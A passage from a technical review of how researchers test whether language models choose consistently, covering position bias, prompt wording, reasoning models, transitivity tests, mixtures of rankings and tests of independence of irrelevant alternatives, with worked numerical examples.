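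To infer preferences from scores, Buchanan and Foster assume that each raw score equals the option's value times a fixed scale, plus a constant that is the same for every option in a prompt but may differ between prompts. The proof does not establish this assumption. They then test the requirements of rational choice separately.

### The portfolio experiment

Their study covers twelve models that were available in June 2026 and answer without extended reasoning. Seven are open-weight models from Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, with between 8 and 70 billion parameters. The other five are closed: two versions of GPT-4o, two of Claude and one of Gemini. The expected returns run from 2% to 18% in steps of one point, and the standard deviations from 10% to 55% in steps of five, which makes 170 portfolios. The researchers scored each model on six diagnostics:

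| Diagnostic | What a consistent chooser does |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Puts all the probability on the labels offered |
| Reflexivity | Gives two identical portfolios equal probability |
| Monotonicity | Favours a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk |
| Transitivity | Ranks three portfolios without a cycle across separate pairs |
| Continuity | Passes through indifference as one portfolio improves gradually from worse than another to better |
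| Independence (IIA) | Keeps the log-odds of two portfolios the same when a third, worse than both, joins the menu |

The models scored highly on transitivity and poorly on independence. All twelve were averse to risk, though further training could change their risk aversion. Reflexivity, which tests whether a model splits its probability evenly between two identical portfolios, matters most for measurement. Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1 out of 1, meaning they gave one of the two portfolios more than 95% of the probability on average. The smaller Llama 3.1 came closest to an even split, at about 58 to 42.

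### Position bias and mirrored menus

These scores reveal position bias, a tendency to choose an option by its place or label instead of its content. This bias also affects questions with a right answer. In an example from *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), researchers asked a small model, Phi-3-mini, what type of energy a radiator gives off. They rotated the four possible answers so that "heat" appeared in each place in turn. The model answered A every time, so it was right only when "heat" came first.

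The standard correction is to present every menu twice, swapping the options' positions the second time. Let L be the log-odds of choosing the first slot over the second in the original order, and M the same log-odds after the swap. The first slot's advantage adds the same amount to both, while the effect of the options' content changes sign, so (L − M)/2 removes the advantage and keeps the effect of content.

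Suppose the log-odds of choosing portfolio A over portfolio B would be 0.8 without any position effect, and being listed first adds 1.2 to a portfolio's log-odds. When A is listed first, its log-odds are 2.0, a probability of 0.88. When B is listed first, its log-odds are 0.4, a probability of 0.60. The model is therefore more likely to choose the first portfolio in both orders. The correction gives (2.0 − 0.4)/2, which recovers A's log-odds of 0.8, a probability of 0.69.

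Averaging the better portfolio's two probabilities, 0.88 and 0.40, gives 0.64 instead. This is how often a user would get the better portfolio if the order were random, but it understates how strongly the content favours that portfolio. The average gets closer to one half as the position bias grows.

The correction still works if a slot's advantage differs from menu to menu, but the advantage must be the same in both layouts of any one menu. For menus of three options, Rajput and colleagues ran all six possible orders.

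Buchanan and Foster also counted how often position decided the outcome. For the seven open-weight models, they checked whether the same slot was the likelier choice in both layouts, which means that swapping the portfolios changed which one the model favoured. Each type of pair gave 1,260 comparisons:

| Type of pair | Same slot won in both layouts | Average size of corrected log-odds |
|---|---|---|
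| One portfolio dominates the other | 0% | 6.1 |
| Higher return against lower risk | 14% | 4.2 |
| Equal value, by the model's estimated preferences | 42% | 1.8 |

The bias matters most when the content gives the model little reason to prefer either portfolio. Buchanan and Foster's figure of 14% is for choices between more return and less risk, which are the kind investors delegate. It contradicts the suggestion in their main results that position bias appears only between identical portfolios and so has no economic cost.

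The equal-value pairs may not have been equal for the models either. Corrected log-odds of 1.8 correspond to a probability of 86%, so the researchers' formula for estimating value was missing something. In some of those 42% of cases, an option that the model favoured may therefore have been replaced by one that it did not.

Wasson and colleagues asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. They built six sets of seven violations and presented every pair in both orders. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and set, reversing the order changed the resulting ranking or changed where it broke down.

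### Labels, wording and separate sessions

If the first option is always labelled A, reversing the order of the options doesn't separate the effect of position from that of the letter. Foster (2026) separated the two in *Do Language Models Mix?* by using three pairs of letters, giving each letter in a pair to each option, and listing the options in both orders, for twelve versions of every question. When Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning answered immediately, it chose an action 48 percentage points more often when the action was labelled Z than when it was labelled W. Buchanan and Foster had tried random labels in the portfolio task and found no meaningful difference, so the size of this effect may depend on the model or the task. Chawla and colleagues gave their options random identifiers as a precaution.

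Wording can also change the bias. Buchanan and Foster repeated the open-weight tests with a compact, table-like prompt and with a neutral rephrasing. Ministral 3's reflexivity score rose from 0.09 to 0.72 with the compact prompt and to 0.29 with the rephrasing. The larger Llama 3.1 put a third of its probability outside the menu with the rephrasing, up from a quarter. A researcher who uses only one wording cannot tell whether a result would hold under another.

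Each question also needs its own session, because a model that can see its earlier answers may take them into account. Foster told six models to choose between two letters with equal probability, ten times in a row, and showed them their earlier choices. Five switched letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions. All 48 sequences from Google's Gemma 4 contained exactly five of each letter, whereas independent coin tosses would produce that split in about 12 of 48. Although the overall share looked right, the standard error formula does not apply to these answers because they were not independent.

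### Models that reason before answering

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The first token then belongs to the reasoning, so its probability says nothing direct about the choice. Reading the probability of the final answer does not help much either, because by then the reasoning has usually settled the matter. Suppose 60% of a model's chains of reasoning lead to A and the rest lead to B. At the end of any one chain, the probability of A will be close to 1 or close to 0, and never 0.6. The choice probability is an average over all the chains the model might have written:

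P(A) = sum over chains r of P(r) × P(A given r)

A researcher can estimate this only by sampling complete answers, including the reasoning. The correspondence with the logit model also no longer holds, because no single set of raw scores represents the options and changing the temperature changes the reasoning as well as the final choice.

The probability a model gives can depend on which chain of reasoning it followed. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two models reason about an uncertain event, such as whether a player in a game of Werewolf was the werewolf. They sampled several chains for each case and asked for a probability several times after each chain. Differences between chains accounted for about half of the variation in the answers to a case.

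Reusing a chain therefore saves less than it appears to. If half of the variation in choices comes from the chain, 25 answers, five from each of five chains, are only as informative as about eight answers each with its own chain.

Foster's experiment is an example of full sampling. Three open-weight and three closed models played a simple game in which one player wins if their actions match and the other wins if they differ. Each decision began in a new conversation, and Foster asked the model to reason and then end with a fixed sentence naming its choice, so that a program could read it. Foster set the temperature to 1 wherever the service allowed it. For a choice probability of 50%, the 95% margin of error was about 4.5 percentage points with 480 answers per decision from the open-weight models, and about nine points with 120 from the closed models.

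In one version of the game, the payoffs gave no reason to favour either action, and the models chose each one about half the time overall. In the matching player's role, Gemma 4 chose whichever action was listed first in all 1,440 of its answers, and the three closed models each did so in 348 to 355 of 360 answers. The choices split evenly only because each action was listed first half the time, so a researcher who reported only the average would have mistaken this habit for indifference.

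Buchanan and Foster also found that reasoning did not remove position bias. They asked four of their small open-weight models to explain their thinking before choosing, and the estimated advantage of the first slot, in log-odds, grew in size in all four:

| Model | Direct answer | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.17 | 2.63 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.38 | 1.52 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.72 | 2.13 |
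| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.30 | −1.14 |

Reasoning also made these models respond more strongly to the portfolios, so part of the increase in bias could reflect more decisive choices. But the bias grew faster than the response to the portfolios. In Llama 3.1, being listed first had about the same effect on choices as 4.5 percentage points of extra return before reasoning and 14 points after it. The change of sign for Qwen 3 is weaker evidence that reasoning affects the bias, because the bias also changed direction without reasoning when the researchers drew a different sample of menus.

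Other evidence is more favourable to reasoning. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models' performance on a question-answering task varies less with the position of the relevant document than other models' performance does. Ajayi and colleagues tested whether strengthening an option ever made a model choose it less often. All three sizes of GPT-5.4 avoided such reversals more often with reasoning switched on, and the smallest avoided them in 58% of cases, up from 25%.

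These findings are compatible if reasoning helps a model find any grounds for a choice, and its choice depends on the order of the options when there are few grounds. Foster likewise found that when models reasoned, the order of the options mattered mainly where the payoffs left a model indifferent.

The order of the options can affect a model's reasoning even when its answer stays the same. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models compared an original research proposal to a version with a planted flaw. Even when a model picked the original in both orders, it reasoned for longer and was less confident if the original came second.

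A direct answer also can't substitute for a reasoned one. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) asked three models about affordable housing, and having them give a rationale before choosing changed between 21% and 35% of their answers. For one of the models, Phi-4, asking for the rationale after the choice also changed 21%, so the prompt format accounts for some of the difference. Anyone who plans to use a model with reasoning switched on needs to measure its choices with reasoning on too.

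Choices made after reasoning are often nearly certain, which makes their probabilities hard to estimate by sampling. When Gemma 4 played the matching player in versions of the game with one larger prize, it made the same choice in all 40 answers to 65 of 72 prompts. Forty identical answers show only that the log-odds of that choice are probably above about 2.6. The log-odds could be 3 on one menu and 8 on another, a large violation of IIA, and the model could still give 40 identical answers on both. To measure such shifts by sampling, a researcher has to use menus on which the model is closer to indifferent, where position bias is strongest.

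## Testing transitivity

Researchers have tested whether language models choose transitively among gambles, investments, moral violations, jokes and city populations. Some found almost no cycles, and others found violations in nearly every case they examined. They disagree largely because their tests differ greatly in what they count as a violation.

### Counting cycles

The simplest test takes three options, records which one the model chooses from each pair, and checks for a cycle. The three choices have eight possible outcomes. Six fit a ranking and two are cycles, one in each direction, so a model that chose at random from each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples.

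Some researchers score only the triples whose first two choices form a chain, such as A over B and B over C. The third choice then produces either a ranking or a cycle, and choosing at random would produce a cycle half the time. This method makes cycles look more common than they are among all triples, because it includes every cycle but leaves out rankings with B at the top or bottom.

A model that chooses at random is much less likely to pass the test when there are more options. Five options form ten pairs, which allow 1,024 patterns of choice, and only 120 of these (12%) match a ranking. For seven options, Wasson and colleagues give the share as 0.24%, or 5,040 of about 2.1 million patterns.

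The number of cycles is also an unreliable measure of how inconsistent a chooser is. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2010) point out in *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* that one set of choices can contain more cycles than another and still need fewer reversals to become a ranking.

Noise causes a bigger problem. Suppose a model chooses A over B with probability 0.7, B over C with probability 0.7, and A over C with probability 0.6. The more likely choice in each pair fits the ranking A, B, C. But if a researcher samples one answer per pair, the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A has probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.196, and the opposite cycle has probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.054. The total probability of a cycle is therefore 0.25, the same as if the model chose by flipping a fair coin for each pair.

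### Weak, moderate and strong transitivity

The stochastic versions of transitivity avoid this problem because they apply to the choice probabilities instead of single answers. The table shows how five sets of probabilities fare, including a test of whether some mixture of rankings could produce them:

| A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
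| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.80 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.51 | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The model from the previous example is in the third row. It passes the weak test because 0.6 is above 0.5, but fails the strong test, which requires at least 0.7.

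The last row is the cycle described earlier. A chooser can produce it by drawing one of three consistent rankings at random, with equal probability, for each choice.

### What strong transitivity assumes about noise

Papers on language models sometimes state that all random utility models satisfy strong transitivity. Chawla and colleagues do so, but they use "random utility model" only for models whose random terms are independent and all follow the same distribution. The statement is true for those models, because the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their values and rises with it. If A is worth more than B and B more than C, the difference between A and C is larger than either of the other two differences, so A must be chosen over C at least as often as A is chosen over B or B over C.

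Not all random utility models meet that condition. The mixture in the last row of the table fails even the weak test, and it is a random utility model because each ranking can stand for one way the total values might turn out.

Strong transitivity can fail when some options have noisier random terms than others, even if the terms are independent. Suppose A, B and C have values of 2, 1 and 0, and their random terms are normally distributed with standard deviations of 0.3, 0.3 and 3. A then beats B 99% of the time, B beats C 63% of the time, and A beats C 75% of the time. Strong transitivity would require A to beat C at least 99% of the time. A model comparing city populations might choose this way if its estimates were precise for two cities and rough for the third, even if its underlying ranking of the cities never changed.

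### Fitting a mixture of rankings

For three options, a mixture of rankings can produce the choice probabilities if and only if they satisfy the triangle inequality, with the options taken in every order:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

This is the same limit as before, that the three probabilities around a cycle can add up to at most 2. In terms of the opposite choices, it becomes:

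P(C over A) ≤ P(B over A) + P(C over B)

The condition is very strict when choices are nearly certain. A model that picks B over A 0.1% of the time, C over B 0.1% of the time, and C over A 0.3% of the time fails, although nobody would notice the inconsistency in practice. The condition is lenient when choices are close to even, and a model that chose between each pair with equal probability would pass.

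For up to five options, checking every triple is enough. With more options, the probabilities must satisfy further conditions, so Wasson and colleagues listed all 5,040 rankings of their seven options and used a computer to search for weights on those rankings that would reproduce the 21 pairwise probabilities.

### Separating noise from cycles

A consistent chooser can fail any of these tests by chance when the number of answers is limited. Researchers use three main methods to allow for this.

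Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, used Bayesian model selection to compare two hypotheses. One allows any choice probabilities, and the other allows only those that satisfy a given version of transitivity. For each hypothesis, the method averages the probability of the observed answers over all the choice probabilities that hypothesis allows. The Bayes factor is the average for the transitive hypothesis divided by the average for the unrestricted one. Song and colleagues counted a factor above 3.16 as substantial evidence for transitivity, one below 0.316 as substantial evidence against it, and anything in between as inconclusive.

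The method favours hypotheses that rule out more combinations of choice probabilities. With five options, about 12% of all possible combinations satisfy weak transitivity and about 5% fit a mixture of rankings. If all combinations are equally likely beforehand and the answers leave no doubt that a condition holds, its Bayes factor approaches 1 divided by its share of the combinations, which is about 8 for weak transitivity and about 20 for the mixture.

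True-and-error models, which the psychologist Michael Birnbaum has used in many experiments, estimate noise from how often answers change when each question is asked twice. Suppose a person has a fixed preference in each pair but gives the wrong answer with probability e, independently each time. The two answers then differ with probability 2e(1 − e), so if 18% of answers change on repetition, the error rate is 10%. Someone with the ranking A, B, C would then produce the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 8.1%, of rounds, but would produce it in two rounds out of two only 0.7% of the time. Someone whose preferences really were cyclical in this way would produce it in both rounds 53% of the time. A repeated cycle is therefore much stronger evidence of intransitive preferences than a cycle that appears once.

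A bootstrap test compares the data with simulated answers from a consistent chooser. Chawla and colleagues calculated each item's average win rate against the others. They then fitted a curve in which the probability of choosing one item over another never falls as the gap between their average win rates grows. From this curve they simulated 1,000 data sets with the same number of answers as the real one. For each, they measured how far the average triple fell short of strong transitivity. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6, for example, fall short by 0.1. If the real shortfall is larger than almost all the simulated ones, sampling noise is unlikely to explain it.

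Even without a logit model, this test assumes that the gap in average win rates determines each probability. The uneven noise in the example above breaks that assumption, so the test can reject a chooser with a single ranking.

### The dispute over human choices

The best-known human evidence against transitivity comes from an experiment that Amos Tversky published in 1969. One set of gambles ran from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00. Each step added 1/24 to the chance of winning and took 25 cents off the prize. Some people ignored the small difference in probability between neighbouring gambles and took the larger prize each time. But between the first and last gambles, the difference between 29% and 46% was too large to ignore, so they chose the better chance, which made their preferences a cycle.

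Tversky had selected participants who seemed likely to choose this way. Later researchers disagreed about how to analyse such data. Regenwetter and colleagues argue that a person's ranking of the options may change from one occasion to the next but be consistent each time. Such a person can fail weak transitivity, so they recommend testing for a mixture of rankings instead. In an experiment published in 2011, they had 18 people choose repeatedly between gambles like Tversky's and found that mixtures fitted nearly all the results.

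Birnbaum objected that this analysis uses only how often each option in a pair was chosen and ignores which choices occurred together. Suppose a person always has cyclical preferences, but the cycle runs in one direction half the time and in the opposite direction the rest. Every pair then splits evenly, so the person passes the mixture test without ever having a consistent ranking. The analysis also required repeated choices to be independent, and Birnbaum argued that those in the 2011 data were not, because people's preferences had shifted during the experiment.

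Regenwetter and colleagues had practical and theoretical reasons for using shares. Five gambles allow 1,024 patterns of choice, and 20 repetitions of each question are too few to estimate how common each pattern is. Treating the pairs as independent leaves only ten probabilities to estimate. Regenwetter and colleagues also object that error models can treat people as extremely unreliable, since under these models someone who chooses each of two gambles half the time must be making errors at a very high rate.

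The two sides disagree more about method than about how people choose. Birnbaum's experiments also found that most choices were consistent with rankings plus error, with estimated error rates from a few percent to more than 20%.

The objection about independence mostly does not apply to language models, since a researcher can get independent answers by asking each question in a new conversation. But those answers do not form patterns, because nothing connects the model's choice between A and B in one conversation with its choice between B and C in another. The data can therefore show that a mixture of rankings fits, but not that the model had any particular ranking during a conversation.

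### Gambles and investments

Song and colleagues gave ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 five sets of five gambles, three from Tversky and two similar to his. Half the versions were base models, trained only to continue text, and half had further training to answer users. The researchers presented every pair of gambles within a set in both orders and in six formats, which varied how the probabilities and prizes were written, and repeated each prompt with ten random seeds. This produced 60,000 choices and 600 Bayes factors, half for weak transitivity and half for the mixture of rankings.

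Only 11 of the 600 gave substantial evidence against transitivity, 10 against the mixture and one against weak transitivity. All 11 came from models trained to answer users, and seven of them came from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct. Six occurred in the format that combined percentages with dollar signs, so the way the gambles were written may matter.

This is weaker evidence of consistency than it appears. Song and colleagues combined the answers from the two presentation orders, giving 20 per pair. A model that ignored the gambles and always named the first one would choose each gamble 10 times out of 20. The Bayes factor would then be close to 20 for the mixture hypothesis and about 1 for weak transitivity. The base models' answers did consistently favour the mixture hypothesis, which could mean that the models shifted between rankings, but position bias would produce the same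 result.

Buchanan and Foster removed position bias from the models' portfolio choices before testing them for cycles. They used 180 triples of portfolios and scored only those in which a model chose A over B and B over C. Four of the twelve models always then chose A over C, as transitivity requires, and seven others did so in 95.7% to 99.4% of the scored triples. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest score, at 85.7%, although the paper's discussion gives 95.7% as the minimum. All twelve models scored far above the 50% expected from random choices.

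The scores changed somewhat with the wording and format of the prompt. Ministral 3 fell from 99.4% to 89.3% when the prompt presented the portfolios in a compact, table-like format. Gemma 2 fell from 98.6% to 89.0% with a neutral rephrasing, while the larger Qwen 3 rose from 98.3% to 100%.

### Moral choices

Wasson and colleagues found that models were less consistent when comparing moral violations. Each of the seven violations in a set broke a different moral principle. In one set, for example, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats, a professor gives a student a bad grade out of dislike, and an American ambassador jokes abroad about the stupidity of Americans. Five models, six sets and two orders of presentation gave the researchers 60 groups of 21 choice probabilities to test.

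In 36 of the 60 groups, none of the 35 triples formed a cycle, so a single ranking fitted the model's choices. In only eight of these groups, six of them from GPT-5.2, the model followed the ranking at least 90% of the time in every pair. A single ranking fitted nine of DeepSeek V3.2's twelve groups, but none of the nine met the 90% threshold.

Only 13 groups fitted a mixture of rankings, which Wasson and colleagues take as a sign that the models rarely choose by drawing from several rankings. However, they read the probabilities directly from the models, so there was no sampling error, and even a very small violation of the triangle inequality counts as a failure. The number of failures therefore does not show how large the violations were.

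Position bias complicates the result too, because the researchers tested each order separately. Suppose a prompt always lists A before B, B before C, and A before C. A model that always picks the first option would appear to rank them A, B, C. With the order reversed, it would appear to rank them C, B, A. Reversing the order can also change real rankings. In one of Grok's sets, cruelty to animals went from the worst violation to the second least bad. In 8 of the 30 combinations of model and set, a ranking fitted the choices in one order but not in the other.

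Averaging the probabilities over all six sets and both orders made four of the five models look consistent. Their average choices fitted both a single ranking and a mixture of rankings, and all four put physical harm first and disloyalty last. But each model's average ranking differed from every ranking found in its separate groups, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had failed the mixture test in all twelve groups.

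If the choices in each set fit a mixture, their averages do too, because a mixture of mixtures is still a mixture. But the averages can easily fit a mixture when the original choices don't. For example, if a model cycles in one direction in the first set and in the opposite direction in the second, the averages are all one half. Averaging can also create a cycle, as Wasson and colleagues show. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 for A over B, B over C and A over C fit a ranking, and so do probabilities of 0.2, 0.9 and 0, but their averages of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45 form a cycle. The fifth model, Llama 4, had cycles in 11 of 35 triples after averaging, slightly more than the roughly nine expected from coin tosses.

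### Several rankings in one model

Chawla and colleagues tested seven open-weight models on four tasks, each with 50 items. They asked about all 1,225 pairs in each task, using four wordings and both orders. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the larger of two American cities, the isotope with the longer half-life, and the pedestrian a self-driving car should hit. The last task came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked the public about such dilemmas.

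In their bootstrap test, violations of strong transitivity were larger than in the simulations for nearly every combination of model and task. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. The violations remained when the researchers analysed each wording and order separately.

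Some of these violations were too small to matter. For Qwen 3.6 on city populations, the average triple fell short of strong transitivity by only 0.02 percentage points more than in the simulations. For OLMo 3 on the Moral Machine, however, the difference was 9.2 percentage points.

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five logit models, each with its own scores for the items:

P(A over B) = sum over k of w_k × P_k(A over B)

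Here w_k is the weight of the k-th logit model, and P_k is its choice probability, including a chance of picking at random. To count how many rankings a language model effectively used, they took the exponential of −sum w_k ln w_k, which is 1 if one ranking has all the weight and 5 if five rankings share it equally.

Describing human answers to the Moral Machine took about 2.6 rankings. The ranking with the most weight, 59%, gave priority to children and pregnant women. The second, with 26%, gave priority to doctors, executives and people who obeyed the crossing signal. Gemma 4 31B's answers took one ranking, which resembled the first human one, while DeepSeek-R1 14B's took 4.9.

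The researchers checked whether the extra rankings were just fitting noise by leaving out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicting them from the rest. In most cases, the mixture predicted the left-out pairs at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest gains on half-lives and the Moral Machine.

These results are good evidence that one logit model is too simple for many language models. They are weaker evidence that the models contain several distinct sets of values, because the factual tasks also needed several rankings, and there the extra rankings reflected confusion about particular items. For example, Denver is the 19th largest US city, but DeepSeek-R1's main ranking put it 41st among the 50 cities, and two others, with a combined weight of 41%, put it third.

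Different mixtures of rankings can also produce the same pairwise choice probabilities. A chooser who follows A, B, C half the time and C, B, A the other half splits every pair evenly. So does one who follows B, A, C half the time and C, A, B the other half. The rankings that a mixture model recovers from pairwise choices may therefore depend on its other assumptions. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their data also can't distinguish several rankings from correlated noise.

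In 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task, the mixture model needed only one ranking even though the bootstrap test had found violations. The largest of these violations was for OLMo 3 on half-lives, where the shortfall from strong transitivity was 7.7 points greater than in the simulations. A mixture of rankings does not explain these cases, but noise that is greater for some items than for others might.

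### Judges, outcomes and budgets

Cycles also affect the evaluation of language models. Developers often use one model as a judge to compare other models' answers, and to save money they may compare every model with a single baseline. Suppose the judge prefers A's answers to B's 60% of the time, B's to C's 60% of the time, and C's to A's 60% of the time. Ranked by win rate, C comes first and B last if the baseline is A, but A comes first and C last if the baseline is B. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Xu, Ruis and colleagues found that judges' preferences are intransitive enough for the choice of baseline to change rankings. They recommend comparing all models with each other and fitting a logit model to the results.

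The win rates can form such a cycle even if the judge ranks the three answers to every question consistently, because A may write the best answers to some questions, B to others and C to the rest.

*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, reports more consistency. The researchers asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving money or an event in the world, and found that cycles became rarer as models became more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle. The researchers then fitted a random utility model with normally distributed noise to the choices. A low rate of cycles supports using a single ranking, but a utility model of this kind can still misestimate how strong the preferences are, because choices can satisfy weak transitivity without satisfying strong transitivity.

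Economists often test consistency by having people divide a budget between two goods at different prices. In *The emergence of economic rationality of GPT* (2023), Chen, Liu and colleagues applied this method to GPT-3.5, with 25 budgets in each of four areas: risk, time, gifts to others and food. The model's choices were more consistent than those of human participants, but they became less consistent when the researchers described the prices in an unusual way or offered a short list of options.

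Suppose a shopper has $10 and buys 2 kg of meat and 4 kg of tomatoes when meat costs $1 a kilo and tomatoes $2. When the prices are swapped, the shopper buys 4 kg of meat and 2 kg of tomatoes. Each time, the other combination would have cost $8. The two choices contradict each other because the shopper chose each combination when the other was available for less. A common score is the largest fraction to which the budgets can be reduced so that such contradictions disappear. Here it is 0.8, because the other combination does not cost less than a budget of $8.

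With two goods, this test provides no separate evidence about transitivity. If choices between two goods contain any contradiction, then the choices from some pair of budgets contradict each other directly, as in the example. This has been known since the 1950s. A cycle across three or more budgets with no contradictory pair requires at least three goods. A high score on two goods therefore shows that the model responds sensibly to prices, but not that it would avoid a cycle among three separate options.

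### Why the results differ

Some of the difference between the portfolio and moral results comes from how strict the tests are. Wasson and colleagues counted a group of 35 triples as failing if even one triple contained a cycle. If each triple independently had a 98.5% chance of avoiding a cycle, only 59% of groups would pass, close to the 60% they found. Triples that share a pair are not independent, so this is only a rough guide, but a 40% failure rate is compatible with cycles in a few percent of triples.

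A change in wording can also produce a cycle more easily when the options are close in value. Suppose a model's log-odds favour A over B by 3 and B over C by 3. If its values were stable, they would favour A over C by 6, and the wording of the third prompt would have to shift the log-odds by more than 6 to produce a cycle. If the first two figures were 0.3, a shift of just over 0.6 would be enough. In a third of the comparisons that Buchanan and Foster used to test for cycles, one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk. Choices between moral violations of similar severity are rarely that easy.

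How consistently a model chooses also depends on the topic, and not only on whether the questions have right answers. A model can apply the same rule to every portfolio's return and risk, because both are numbers. A question about two cities has a right answer, but a model with patchy knowledge may make different errors for different pairs. Chawla and colleagues found that no topic consistently required the most rankings to describe a model's choices. Gemma 4's choices required one ranking for moral dilemmas and about three for jokes, while Gemma 3's required about two for moral dilemmas and one for jokes.

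Reasoning before answering may reduce cycles, but the evidence is limited. Tak and colleagues found an improvement in a score that combines transitivity with three other conditions. Wasson and colleagues tested models only with reasoning switched off. Chawla and colleagues tested some models that reason first, such as DeepSeek-R1 and OLMo 3, and these still violated strong transitivity in all four tasks.

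## Testing independence of irrelevant alternatives

Transitivity tests compare choices across different pairs of options, while tests of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) compare choices between the same two options as the rest of the menu changes. Almost every language model tested for IIA has failed, but how badly depends heavily on the measure used.

### The direct test

Suppose a model chooses A with probability 0.60 and B with probability 0.40 when they are the only options. Adding C changes the probabilities to 0.45 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.10 for C. The log-odds of A against B fall from ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.405 to zero. Under IIA they would have stayed at 0.405, and with C at 0.10, A would have had probability 0.54 and B 0.36.

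Buchanan and Foster convert the shift into an index between 0 and 1:

index = 2 / (1 + exp(|shift|))

A score of 1 means no shift. In the example exp(0.405) is 1.5, so the index is 2/2.5, or 0.8.

If the researcher estimated these probabilities from 200 answers per menu, the standard error of the log-odds is 0.144 for the pair and 0.149 for the menu of three. The standard error of the shift is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 0.21. The shift is 1.95 standard errors from zero, just short of the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level, so the evidence is marginal. The researcher would need about 410 answers per menu to have an 80% chance of detecting a true shift of this size.

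Smaller shifts take far more answers to detect. A shift of 0.1 equals two standard errors only with around 3,400 answers per menu. *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* (Seshadri and Ugander, 2020) recounts that Luce considered this same comparison when he introduced his model and estimated that it would take thousands of observations, which is about right for a shift of this size.

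In the example, B's probability also rose, from 0.40 to 0.45. No random utility model allows this if the values and random terms stay the same when the menu changes, because a new option can't cause B to be chosen on an occasion when A's total was higher. Economists use the term regularity for the condition that adding an option never raises the probability of another. The bus commuters violate IIA but satisfy regularity, since the blue bus only takes passengers from the red one. A violation of IIA alone may therefore mean that some options are close substitutes, but a violation of regularity rules out every random utility model with stable values and random terms. With 200 answers per menu, the rise of 0.05 is only about one standard error, so the example gives little evidence against regularity.

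### Choosing the third option

IIA applies to any third option, but the choice of C determines what a shift can reveal:

| Option added to A and B | Possible cause of a shift |
|---|---|
| Unrelated to both | The length or make-up of the list affects the choice |
| Similar to B | C takes more of its share from B than from A |
| Worse than both | An option that nobody should want changes the comparison |
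| Worse than B but not worse than A (a decoy) | B looks better next to C |
| A clone of B | B and C divide B's share between them |

A clone is useful because two theories make opposite predictions about it. Suppose A and B again start at 0.60 and 0.40. The logit model treats the clone as a separate option with the same value as B, so the probabilities become 0.43 for A and 0.29 each for B and the clone. The log-odds of A against B stay the same, but the log-odds of A against B and the clone together fall by ln 2, or 0.69.

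In Amos Tversky's theory of elimination by aspects, a chooser picks a feature, discards the options that lack it, and repeats this until one option is left. Suppose A is chosen with probability 0.60 and B with probability 0.40, and a clone of B is added. The clone has all of B's features, so each feature eliminates both or neither. A keeps its probability of 0.60, while B and the clone get 0.20 each. The log-odds of A against B rise by 0.69, but the log-odds of A against B and the clone together stay the same as those of A against B before the clone was added.

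A test for decoy effects should compare two menus of three options. Both menus contain A and B, but one adds a decoy that only A dominates and the other adds a decoy that only B dominates. IIA requires the log-odds of choosing A over B to be the same on both menus. If a researcher instead compares A and B alone with a menu that includes a decoy, any shift could come from the longer list rather than the decoy.

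The third option should also give no relevant information about A and B. Otherwise the model may have a good reason to change its choice, like the diner who took frogs' legs as a sign of a good kitchen.

### Order and random variation

A menu of three options has six possible orders. Averaging the log-odds of A against B over all six cancels any fixed advantage of a position, because A and B each appear in every position equally often. Three rotations (ABC, BCA and CAB) also cancel it, but B never comes directly before A in them, so an effect of neighbouring options could remain.

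Random variation is harder to deal with, because it makes the shift look larger than it is. Suppose a hosted service's log-odds vary between identical requests with a standard deviation of 0.1. Two measurements of the same menu then typically differ by 0.14, even though nothing has changed. From their two runs of every menu, Rajput and colleagues therefore calculate:

excess = shift² − (r₃² + r₂²)/2

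Here r₃ is the difference between the two runs of the three-option menu, and r₂ is the same difference for the pair. Each difference contains two independent errors, so its square is on average twice the variance of one error. Half the sum of the squares therefore equals, on average, the amount that noise adds to the squared shift. Averaged over many questions, the excess equals the average squared true shift, and the square root of that average gives a typical size for the true shift. The correction can't remove an error that recurs in every run, such as rounding.

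### Testing IIA in records of past choices

Analysts who only have records of past choices often can't add or remove options as an experimenter can. *Specification Tests for the Multinomial Logit Model* (Hausman and McFadden, 1984) gives the best-known test of IIA for such data. The test fits a logit model to all the choices, then drops everyone who chose C and fits the model again to the remaining choices between A and B. If the logit model is right, IIA holds and the two fits should give about the same coefficients.

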